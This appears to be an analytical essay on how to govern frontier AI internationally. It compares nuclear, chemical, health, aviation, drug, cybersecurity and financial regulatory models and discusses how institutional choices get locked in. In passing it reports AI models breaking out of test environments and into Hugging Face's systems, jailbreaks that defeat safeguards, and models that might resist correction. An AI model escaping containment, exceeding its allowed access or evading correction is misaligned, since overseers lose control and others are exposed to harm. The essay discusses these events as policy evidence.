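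AI has also prompted warnings. *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (Global Issues, September 2026) reported that debate over AI had intensified after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had also just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient".

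The escapes also exposed a gap, because no international body had a right to hear about them promptly. They make a good case for a duty to report incidents, but are weaker evidence for a cap on compute, since a model can escape from a badly built test environment however much compute was used to train it.

The politics are also much less favourable than in 1991. The next AI scandal will most likely involve an American or Chinese company, and either government can obstruct an agreement in a way that Iraq could not after its defeat. The United States, which led the work on the protocol, now opposes global rules for AI.

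Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks states could all agree to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for a disaster. Browne (2026) argues that no government gains if anyone builds a technology that nobody can control. That argument works if governments believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But a government that expects to control its own superintelligence has a reason to build one, and changing its mind might take the sort of shock Browne hopes to avoid.

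Browne also warns that humanity would not get a second chance. If he is right, the history of the IAEA and the WHO is less comforting than defenders suggest, because both improved their rules after failures that the world survived.

### Combining parts of several institutions

Many defenders of these models would borrow only some of their functions. In 2023 Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and co-authors described four possible bodies for AI. One would build scientific agreement about the risks, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. A second would set safety standards and might check whether countries followed them. A third would help poorer countries get access to advanced AI, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. Governments could set up whichever bodies they were ready for, and the UN's new scientific panel already resembles the first.

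Some functions give governments a reason to accept others, as the NPT's offer of technical help did for inspections. If one AI body provided the benefits and another carried out inspections, a government could join the first and ignore the second. Linking membership of the two would solve this, but would bring back much of the difficulty of negotiating a single large agency.

In 2024 Akash Wasil and co-authors compared international agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. They examined each agreement's purpose, its powers, how members governed it and what happened when someone broke the rules. They concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification, a workable balance of power between countries and a way to keep up with fast-changing technology. Their study of broken rules is useful because people who promote these institutions tend to focus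 on the successes.

Foreign inspections are hard to combine with rules that change quickly, because a government that admits inspectors usually wants to know exactly what they may see and which rules they will apply. After five years of preparation, the IAEA's 1997 Model Additional Protocol still took months of formal negotiation, partly because governments wanted advance notice of inspections and limits on both inspectors' access and the use of their information.

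### NPT+ and Chips for Peace

Nicholas Emery-Xu and co-authors propose a regime they call "NPT+", which would combine non-proliferation with norms about use. Only a few states would have the most dangerous AI, and they would agree on what they must not do with it. Emery-Xu and co-authors consider this combination the only international approach with a strong record for powerful military technologies. Hatz notes that they also take seriously the more radical idea of international control, though they admit that it would require states to give up much of their sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

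The norm against using nuclear weapons has held since 1945, but it has the advantage that everyone would notice a violation. A government could use AI to search another country's networks for months without anyone being sure who was responsible. Norms against less visible weapons have a worse record. The "plus" in NPT+ is therefore weakest for the cyberattacks that worry governments most now.

NPT+ would also divide the world into states that are allowed to have the technology and states that are not, a problem Emery-Xu's group acknowledge. India has always refused to join the NPT because it considers the same kind of division unfair. Resentment could be worse with AI, because countries would be giving up a tool for running hospitals and businesses as well as a possible weapon.

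"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, offers excluded countries more. It is modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". As Hatz describes it, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. This is more practical than a universal treaty because a group of allies could begin without waiting for the UN or China.

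Atoms for Peace is a mixed precedent. Under a similar sharing policy, Canada helped India build a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The main exporting countries then agreed on stricter rules for nuclear sales. A country that received chips for medical research could divert them even more easily, because it would only need to run different software.

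Eisenhower had motives besides safety. Röhrlich writes that Eisenhower wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military side. Chinese officials would probably suspect a club of American allies of similar motives, and would have even more reason to build up their own chip industry. If they succeeded, the club would have much less to withhold from China.

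### The argument of Robinson and Üzümcü

Robinson and Üzümcü base their argument on the world's record with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Üzümcü's time running the OPCW, from 2010 to 2018, supports the idea that inspectorates can adapt. Its staff were used to working with cooperative governments, but in 2013 they had to help remove about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from Syria during a civil war. No country would take the most dangerous ones, so an American crew neutralised them on a ship in the Mediterranean. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give it the new power to say who was responsible for chemical attacks.

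The argument's main weakness is its loose standard for what counts as governing a risk. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, COVID-19 killed millions, and Syria kept using chemical weapons after supposedly giving them up. Defenders can reasonably answer that things would have been worse without the institutions, and that many more countries were once expected to have the bomb. But a system that usually works is much less reassuring if the risk from AI is existential, as the article's title suggests.

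The chemical weapons ban also had an easier goal. By the time states agreed to it, the United States and the Soviet Union had already decided to destroy most of their stocks, which were dangerous to store and of doubtful military value. Hardly any government sees advanced AI as a liability it should give up.

### When the original's record stops counting

When the IAEA and the WHO changed their rules, they kept their staff, members and budgets and still dealt with much the same hazards. The proposals for AI would apply parts of an institution to a different hazard. The agencies' reforms are therefore only weak evidence that this will work, so it helps to look at earlier attempts to move inspections from one field to another.

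Chemical weapons are the encouraging case. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted the nuclear method of declarations and inspections, which worked reasonably well because inspectors can measure and sample chemicals, much as they do uranium.

Biological weapons are the discouraging case. In 1995 states began to negotiate a system of declarations and visits for the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk, and the convention still has no inspectorate. Those may not have been the only US reasons, but cheating would indeed have been hard to detect. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a tiny sample can become a large stock within days, so counting fermenters or samples reveals little.

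AI models are closer to germs than to nerve gas in this respect, though the data centre needed to train a frontier model is much easier to find than a fermenter.

A sensible test for an adapted model is whether it keeps the part that made the original work. The IAEA has been good at detecting missing nuclear material because its inspectors can measure how much is present. An AI agency might do well to have auditors read engineers' messages, but the IAEA's success with plutonium would not be evidence for that. Bank supervisors, who read internal records, would be a more relevant comparison.

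An AI version of the health regulations passes this test more easily, because the duty to report early and the WHO's right to follow up on reports from outside sources could both apply to AI with few changes. It would also have the weaknesses seen in 2014, when the response to Ebola was months late.

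## How could a poor first choice become hard to undo?

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would do little lasting harm if governments could correct its faults within a year. The critics' warnings that the model fits AI poorly therefore depend on lock-in, meaning that an early choice becomes hard to reverse. Social scientists have studied why some early choices last long after people regret them, and their explanations fit some AI proposals much better than others.

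### Why early choices gain strength

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates the problem with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Almost any final mix is possible, and the first few draws largely decide it. Adding ten black balls at the start raises the black share from 50% to 92%, but adding them when the urn holds 500 of each colour raises it only to 50.5%.

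Pierson takes four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied why some technologies beat better ones. All four could affect an AI agency that monitors training runs. For example, the agency would have high set-up costs, so keeping its system would seem cheaper than building another. Its staff would become skilled at auditing chip records and have less reason to learn anything else. Companies that had paid to comply with one government's definition would want other governments to use it too.

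The last cause is that people back whatever they think others will back. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects this to happen with the voluntary model reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026. It warns that if most developers take part, those that stay out may face informal pressure and damage to their reputations.

Pierson thinks lock-in is usually worse in politics than in business. A company with a bad product loses customers to competitors, but a bad government agency seldom has any. A change also has immediate drawbacks for the politicians who make it, while the benefits may go to their successors. In 1981 President Reagan's budget director declined to spend political capital on the pension system's long-term finances, calling them "some other guy's problem". Lawmakers sometimes deliberately make rules hard to change because they expect their opponents to win power eventually.

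Mistaken beliefs about a policy can also survive for years because it is hard to tell whether the policy is working. Secrecy makes this worse, because if only the officials who run a programme can see its results, the people best placed to notice a failure are those whose careers are tied to the programme.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that lock-in matters only when people could have known of a better option and chosen it. They thought markets usually prevented such mistakes, because investors can profit from backing the better technology. Pierson replied that nobody can raise venture capital to build a better public institution. Locking in the AI proposals would arguably meet even this strict test, since critics have pointed out many of the proposals' faults before governments have adopted anything.

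Pierson allows for an important exception. A government can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric units, and this works when switching places little burden on people and the main difficulty is coordination. He thinks governments are much less likely to succeed when the burden is large.

### From a threshold to a crash programme

A numerical threshold is the easiest of the main borrowings to reverse. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked it with one signature less than fifteen months later. But California put the same figure in its own law later in 2025, so the threshold outlasted the order. The export order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days, but the Commerce Department kept the power to impose another.

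A threshold can also remain unchanged when the law makes it easy to change. *Article 51*, the European Commission's official copy of part of the AI Act, requires the Commission to amend the Act's 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, which it can do without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would tell member states about its plans for an update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to show that a model above the threshold was not a systemic risk.

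The review was still among the Commission's priorities in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold was still 10^25 at the end of July, perhaps partly because of disagreement about which way to move it. Raising it would relieve companies, but it would also miss more capable models because training keeps getting more efficient.

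A classification regime is hard to reverse. The "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons information dates from 1946 and is still law, even though Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954. Officials can declassify particular facts, and the Act requires them to keep reviewing what they could release. But they have reason to keep facts secret, because they cannot take back a dangerous fact once it is released, and hardly anyone will notice if a harmless one stays classified. The Energy Department did not declassify most of its laser fusion research until 1993, years after scientists in other countries had begun publishing similar work.

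Much of the secrecy around nuclear weapons has probably lasted because it is useful, since a warhead design from the 1950s could still help someone build a bomb. This reason would apply less to an AI secrecy law. A training method that gives one company an advantage this year may be common knowledge in two years, but the law's officials, clearances and penalties could remain.

In one sense a crash programme is easier to stop than a secrecy law, because Congress has to keep paying for it. The United States spent about $1 billion over 15 years on a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The aircraft was never close to being useful. In 1958 a trade magazine falsely reported that the Soviet Union was already flying one, which helped supporters argue for more money.

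A crash programme to build superintelligence would be the hardest of the three choices to reverse, because its main effects could continue after its funding ended. Rivals had nothing to fear from the bomber once it was cancelled. But by the time Congress cancelled a superintelligence programme, China might already have started its own in response, which Congress could not cancel. The American models would also still exist, and if someone had stolen the weights, closing the laboratory would not recover them.

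### Rules inside treaties

This ranking can change with the kind of law that contains the rule. A threshold in a presidential order may last only until the next election, while the same threshold in the main text of a treaty could last for decades. States have never amended the NPT. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the treaty's members, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every member then on the IAEA's board. In 1999 the IAEA's members agreed to enlarge that board from 35 seats to 43, but more than 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

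Governments can sometimes work around a treaty they cannot amend, as they did with the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Willing countries could adopt the protocol without waiting for the rest, but those that most needed inspecting could stay out.

The AI Act is easier to amend than a treaty, and the EU has already amended it. The Act relies on technical standards to show companies how to comply with its rules on high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the bodies writing those standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026. The EU therefore postponed the high-risk rules, some until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028.

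So lawmakers could change a major AI law two years after publishing it, but they changed its dates more readily than its design. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, says the amendments keep the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has only gained time. Raposo believes the Act overregulates, so she was likely to be disappointed by anything short of a redesign. Her complaint still fits the theory well, because existing institutions lose almost nothing when a deadline is moved back, while a new way of classifying AI systems would make much of the work already done on standards useless.

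### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a better design has risks too, because technology can become locked in while governments are still deciding. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s, and in 1988 a graduate student's experimental program spread out of control, reaching 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted the student, but the weaknesses remained. By the early 2000s, so many companies and users depended on the network that it was too late to rebuild its foundations.

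Regulation in the 1970s might not have made the internet safer. Officials might have chosen poor security rules, or restricted the network so heavily that it never became useful. But the example shows that a government loses some options by waiting, because companies and users keep making choices that are hard to reverse.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates. They compare AI with a new epidemic, in which closing borders may work in the first weeks, when officials know least, but achieve little once the disease is everywhere. This is a good argument for acting early on a danger that spreads, but a weaker one for a permanent institution, since governments normally reopen their borders afterwards.

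An institution also needs time to become competent. The EU's power to demand access to frontier models began on 2 August 2026, days after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. That is very few people to examine the products of several of the world's richest companies, but a government that had waited for a perfect law would have had none. An agency's training and equipment make it hard to replace, but they also make it useful in an emergency.

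A rough calculation can show when a flawed institution is better than none. Let q be the chance that a serious incident happens before a better design is ready, W the damage it would do, and e the share of that damage a flawed institution would prevent. Let m be the chance that the institution turns out to be a misfit, c the yearly cost of living with a misfit, and T the number of years it would take to replace. Acting now is worthwhile if

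q × e × W > m × c × T

Suppose the incident would cause 1,000 units of harm and a poorly suited institution causes 5 units a year. The table shows how long governments could be stuck with the institution before waiting would have been better.

| Chance of an incident first (q) | Damage prevented (e) | Chance of misfit (m) | Longest acceptable T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 100% | 4 years |
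| 5% | 10% | 50% | 2 years |
| 20% | 2% | 50% | 1.6 years |
| 20% | Makes the damage worse | 50% | None |

Nobody knows the real values, and the formula leaves out the chance that governments would learn from a flawed institution how to build a better one. The formula still helps explain why someone could reasonably support one hasty measure and oppose another. A duty to report incidents would probably prevent some damage and be easy to revise, so governments can accept a high chance of getting the details wrong. A secrecy law needs a much stronger case, because T could be several decades. A crash programme may belong in the last row, since a race could make a serious accident more likely and more damaging.

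### Ways to keep a choice open

The simplest remedy is an expiry date, which requires supporters of a rule to argue for it again instead of requiring opponents to assemble a majority for repeal. Under a 2009 presidential order, most classified US government records of historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an agency justifies an exemption. This system doesn't cover restricted data on nuclear weapons, which helps explain why its secrecy has lasted so long. For AI research, 25 years would be far too long, but a secrecy order could lapse after one year unless officials gave reasons to renew it.

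Companies that benefit from a temporary rule can make it permanent in practice. In 1957 Congress limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. The limit was supposed to last ten years, while private insurers learned about the risks. Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2065. But an expiry date can also end a useful agreement, as it did with the last American-Russian treaty on strategic weapons.

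A scheduled review is a milder safeguard, because the rule continues whatever the reviewers decide. The US standards agency NIST calls its voluntary AI risk framework a "living document" and promises to review it regularly, with public comment. Kolt and colleagues note that none of the prominent frameworks they compared, including this one, specifies what information should lead to a change. They say this isn't necessarily a defect, since nobody can list every contingency in advance. But without such a specification, it is easy to hold a review and then ignore it. NPT members review their treaty about every five years, and their last three review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed final document.

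Governments can also put technical details in an annex that they can change by a simpler procedure, as with the chemical treaty's lists. The AI Act's compute threshold is in the main text, but the Commission can update it, which has a similar effect. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular review periods for the EU's compute threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and experts. That might have prevented some of the Commission's delay. Bommasani and colleagues go further and want officials to be able to replace the measure as well as the number. The Commission can add other indicators, but dropping compute from the Act would probably need new legislation.

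These powers make a rule less predictable for companies and give officials more discretion. Lawmakers can limit that discretion without giving up the speed. For instance, the European Parliament and the member states can each block the Commission's changes to the threshold, but the changes take effect if neither objects in time.

Publishing the criteria for a rule helps outsiders notice when the rule has stopped working. An annex to the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, including the model's abilities, the compute used to train it and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Anyone can compare the Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations with public estimates and see that it misses some very capable models. Nobody outside the US government can run the same check on the NSA's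 test for frontier models, which is classified. The export order of June 2026 was even more opaque. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported that the government had not published the order's text. Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the security concern and asked for a process "grounded in technical facts", according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*.

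Companies can design around published criteria. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that companies learn to satisfy regulatory categories while the underlying harm continues. For example, a developer could stop training just short of 10^25 FLOP and improve the model in ways that don't count toward the total. The AI Act lets the Commission designate such a model anyway, using the broader published list of criteria. The developer then knows what officials will consider, but cannot be sure that staying below the compute threshold will avoid designation.

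## Would models from aviation, medicine or cybersecurity fit AI better?

Few critics of the nuclear template want to leave AI unregulated. Horowitz and Kahn, who made the three-property argument against nuclear models, write in AI Frontiers that standards bodies would suit AI better because they manage technologies that many people and countries already have. Their examples include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). They also point out that institutions already oversee almost every use of AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, and would rather upgrade those institutions than create new ones.

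These alternatives depend on certain conditions too. A fair comparison should also include the two problems that led states to set up nuclear institutions: a single disaster too severe to tolerate, and a government that refuses to take part.

### Aviation

ICAO grew out of a treaty signed in Chicago in 1944. It sets minimum standards for civil flying, but national regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certify aircraft, and other countries generally accept their certificates. A manufacturer first agrees with the regulator which rules apply to a new airliner and how to show that the design meets them. The usual target for any failure that could destroy the aircraft is less than one occurrence per billion flight hours. Engineers can make a credible case that a design meets this target because they know how often parts such as pumps and sensors fail, and they can install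 backups.

Nobody can calculate a comparable number for a frontier model, which has no separate parts with known failure rates. The model may also change after approval. The FAA's plan for AI on aircraft distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Certification suits learned AI better, because a learning system may soon stop matching its certificate.

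In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a regulator modelled on the FAA. Outside testers would check every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's framework could not block anything.

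Amodei, a leading advocate of the aviation model, thinks cars, planes and drugs are the best comparison for now. But he says the most powerful systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules than that model provides.

A certificate for release would also come too late for some accidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, which rules about public release would not have covered. *Certified Safe*, a detailed proposal based on the FAA's process, would therefore require developers to get permission before they train a large model. They would have to show the regulator their security measures and estimate how the model's abilities would develop. This is sensible, but it goes well beyond aviation practice. An unfinished airliner in a hangar endangers hardly anyone, so the FAA's experience offers little guidance on supervising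 this stage.

Aviation's approach to accident investigation would transfer to AI more easily. Under ICAO's rules, investigators try to prevent future crashes, not assign blame, which makes pilots and engineers more willing to talk. An AI investigator with a right to see companies' logs could examine a break-in like the one at Hugging Face without relying on the developer's account of what happened.

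But a society can learn from an accident only if it survives. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The following March, a second crash in Ethiopia killed 157. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA took 20 months to clear it again. Aviation became safe because people learned from many such crashes, none of which threatened a whole country.

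Countries can put pressure on governments that ignore aviation safety rules by denying their airlines access. The European Union, for instance, bans airlines it considers unsafe from its airspace. This pressure has limits. In 2022, after Western sanctions, Russia put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register and kept flying them at home despite a public safety warning from ICAO. The people most at risk were passengers in Russia, whereas a dangerous AI model in a country that ignored the rules could harm people anywhere with an internet connection.

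ICAO isn't especially quick either. The 1944 treaty has an article on pilotless aircraft, but *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (ATC News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ICAO's legal committee still saw a need for more work on how the treaty applies to them.

### Medicine

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required evidence that drugs were safe before they could be sold. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that drugs work. Companies now test a drug for a particular disease in larger and larger trials, and the FDA decides whether the benefits justify the risks. *Food and Drug Regulations*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises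 the president on telecommunications, adds that the system discloses the remaining risks as side effects and includes reporting after the drug is on sale.

This approach appeals to people worried about AI because the developer would have to show that a model was safe, instead of the regulator having to show that it was dangerous.

Trials find common problems but often miss rare ones. If each use has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients with no case of liver failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above one in 1,000. Similarly, if a developer tests a model on a million requests and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be three in a million. At that rate, a service handling a billion requests a day would give 3,000 dangerous answers daily.

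Even that assumes the test requests resemble the real ones. Some users of AI models search for wording that will defeat a safeguard, whereas patients don't search for a dose that will make a drug fail.

Drug regulation also needs a definite product and use. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* concludes that this approach works best for finished applications. A hospital can test whether a tool finds tumours in scans. To test the general-purpose AI model underneath, evaluators would have to identify every possible harm in advance, which the institute calls "potentially intractable". The FDA's experience supports this distinction. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* reports that the agency has authorised almost 1,000 medical devices that use AI, but says language models need special evaluation methods.

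Even these narrower products have some problems that appear only after sale. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes regularly retesting AI devices whose unpredictable outputs could hurt patients. Regular retesting would be worth copying for general models too, because it doesn't require predicting everything that might go wrong.

Carpenter (2024) lists several ways drug regulation fits AI poorly: the product is hard to define, nobody can estimate the probability of some harms, risks can spread from one place to another, and many developers may build models where regulators can't see them. The last two matter most for catastrophes. Withdrawing a bad drug from sale protects new patients, but withdrawing a model would not stop the spread of a pathogen that someone had already made with its help.

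Opponents of an FDA for AI complain more about delay. According to Amodei, drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a model reviewed at that pace would be obsolete long before approval. New kinds of aircraft also face slow approval. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill to speed up approval of electric air taxis, which has historically taken years. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the office that issues driving licences in the United States. He predicted that it would create long queues and handicap the United States because China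 "will not adopt the same constraints".

The comparison with drugs exaggerates the likely delay. Drug trials take years partly because diseases and side effects take years to develop, while testers can put many questions to a model in a day. Whether models had to queue for testing would depend largely on the number of testers. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, at $15 million, which is tiny for this job. Sacks's point about China is harder to answer, because medicine has no mechanism for getting a rival country to adopt the same standard. It doesn't need one, since each country decides which drugs its own patients may take.

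### Cybersecurity

Software companies sell products with flaws and fix them later. Someone who finds a security flaw usually tells the company privately and agrees to wait, often for 90 days, before publishing. The deadline matters because companies used to ignore such reports. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can pass the report on to them. A public catalogue gives each known flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same one.

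Of these models, only cybersecurity starts from an intelligent opponent who will adapt to every defence, so it best fits the misuse of AI. It could also fill a gap, because researchers who find dangerous flaws in frontier models have nowhere safe to report them, according to an essay in AI Frontiers. A confidential report with a deadline would have been a calmer way to handle the Fable 5 jailbreak than an export order.

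But disclosure helps only if someone can repair the flaw. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can change it for every customer at once, but the repair may not work. Programmers can often fix a security hole by correcting the line of code that caused it. A jailbreak has no such line, so developers retrain the model or add a filter, and a user may get round either by rephrasing the request. In 2023 researchers found that a single string of odd characters could often defeat the safeguards of several companies' models.

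People normally install a security update because the flaw puts them at risk. That assumption fails for open-weight models, because the person who would have to install the fix for a jailbreak may be the one who wants to misuse the model.

One model from cybersecurity is norms for how states behave. Klyman and Piliero argue that governments can limit what states do with a technology even when they can't contain it. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and suggest a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. The 2015 pledge followed US criminal charges against Chinese officers and a threat of sanctions, so it didn't rest on goodwill alone. Security firms saw less commercial theft from China for a while afterwards, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge.

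Their other precedents are stronger. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised to stop dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships and to give notice of hazardous activities. The agreement restricted conduct, so new ships and weapons didn't make it obsolete. Klyman and Piliero would adapt the notice rule to AI incidents and the start of large training runs. But a captain could see a breach at sea, whereas a government might never learn of a training run that its rival failed to announce.

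They also like the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, and Moscow eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had asked for. Similar liability for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their developers. It would deter less if the damage was greater than any country could pay for, or if nobody could trace it to a particular model.

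### What governments and companies have built

The model with the most support in Washington in 2026 came from finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who must join and fund it. A government agency supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) argues that this arrangement suits AI because industry experts can write rules faster than officials and the body could pay engineers the $1 million a year they expect. Google adopted the idea in June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind promoted it in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version.

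The White House was circulating a draft order by August, but it stalled, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. According to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

The three companies then planned their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to start by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors without government oversight. Its enforcement powers were still unclear. The plan copies FINRA but leaves out the supervisor and compulsory membership that make FINRA's rules effective. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably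 be outside the first round. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to Geo News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Even a supervised version would have problems that FINRA doesn't. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for flattering credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It also points out that an AI examination, unlike an audit of a stockbroker, could produce information valuable to a foreign military. Thomas would give most board seats to independent members, which would reduce the conflict of interest. He admits that no scheme can fully control foreign models, and thinks the lasting solution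 is for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Aviation works this way, and doing the same for AI would require the same trust between regulators.

The FRONTIER Act, which was still a bill in Congress in late 2026, would let a Commerce Department official license independent verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

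The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act draws on product safety law, as Hatz notes, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a dangerous general-purpose model off the European market. This resembles a regulator's power to ground an aircraft, though developers don't need a certificate before they launch a model. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia and Indonesia, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents it mainly as a response to developing countries' wish for a share in AI. That September, the Finnish-Norwegian group wanted more, including compulsory testing and perhaps a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A day earlier,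 OpenAI had proposed its own international standards, which Curi describes in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (2026).

### Several bodies at once

Kamel (2024) expected and welcomed this sort of spread in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*. He argues for a "pluralistic approach" in which many institutions share the work, and notes that 40 UN agencies reported 281 AI projects in 2022. But these projects do not necessarily amount to a system of rules. Only a quarter were reported as collaborations with governments or academia, and his main example is a project to help peace mediators use AI.

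Overlapping regulators can still save lives. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and European regulators followed, while the FAA, the regulator closest to Boeing, waited until the third day. If AI regulators overlapped, others could likewise act when one was slow or too friendly with a developer. Overlap would help much less with a danger that falls between regulators, such as a model that a company uses only internally, because each could assume that another was watching it.

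Loss of control is the hardest problem to fit into any of these models. Aircraft, pills and ordinary software don't resist correction, so none of the three systems had to plan for a product that might. The rules for high-containment laboratories come closer, because they apply before work starts and assume that the hazard will escape if it can. If governments decided that no containment was good enough, they would have to limit large training runs instead, which would require something like nuclear inspections.

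| Problem | Model whose assumptions fit best | What it still lacks for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in a product with a defined use | Medicines and medical device rules before sale, aviation-style investigation afterwards | A way to test general models for every use |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Cybersecurity disclosure and repair | A reliable repair for jailbreaks, and any repair for copied weights |
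| State rivalry | Agreements on conduct, such as Incidents at Sea | A way to notice secret breaches |
| Loss of control | Laboratory containment, with permission before training | Proof that containment will hold against a more capable model |
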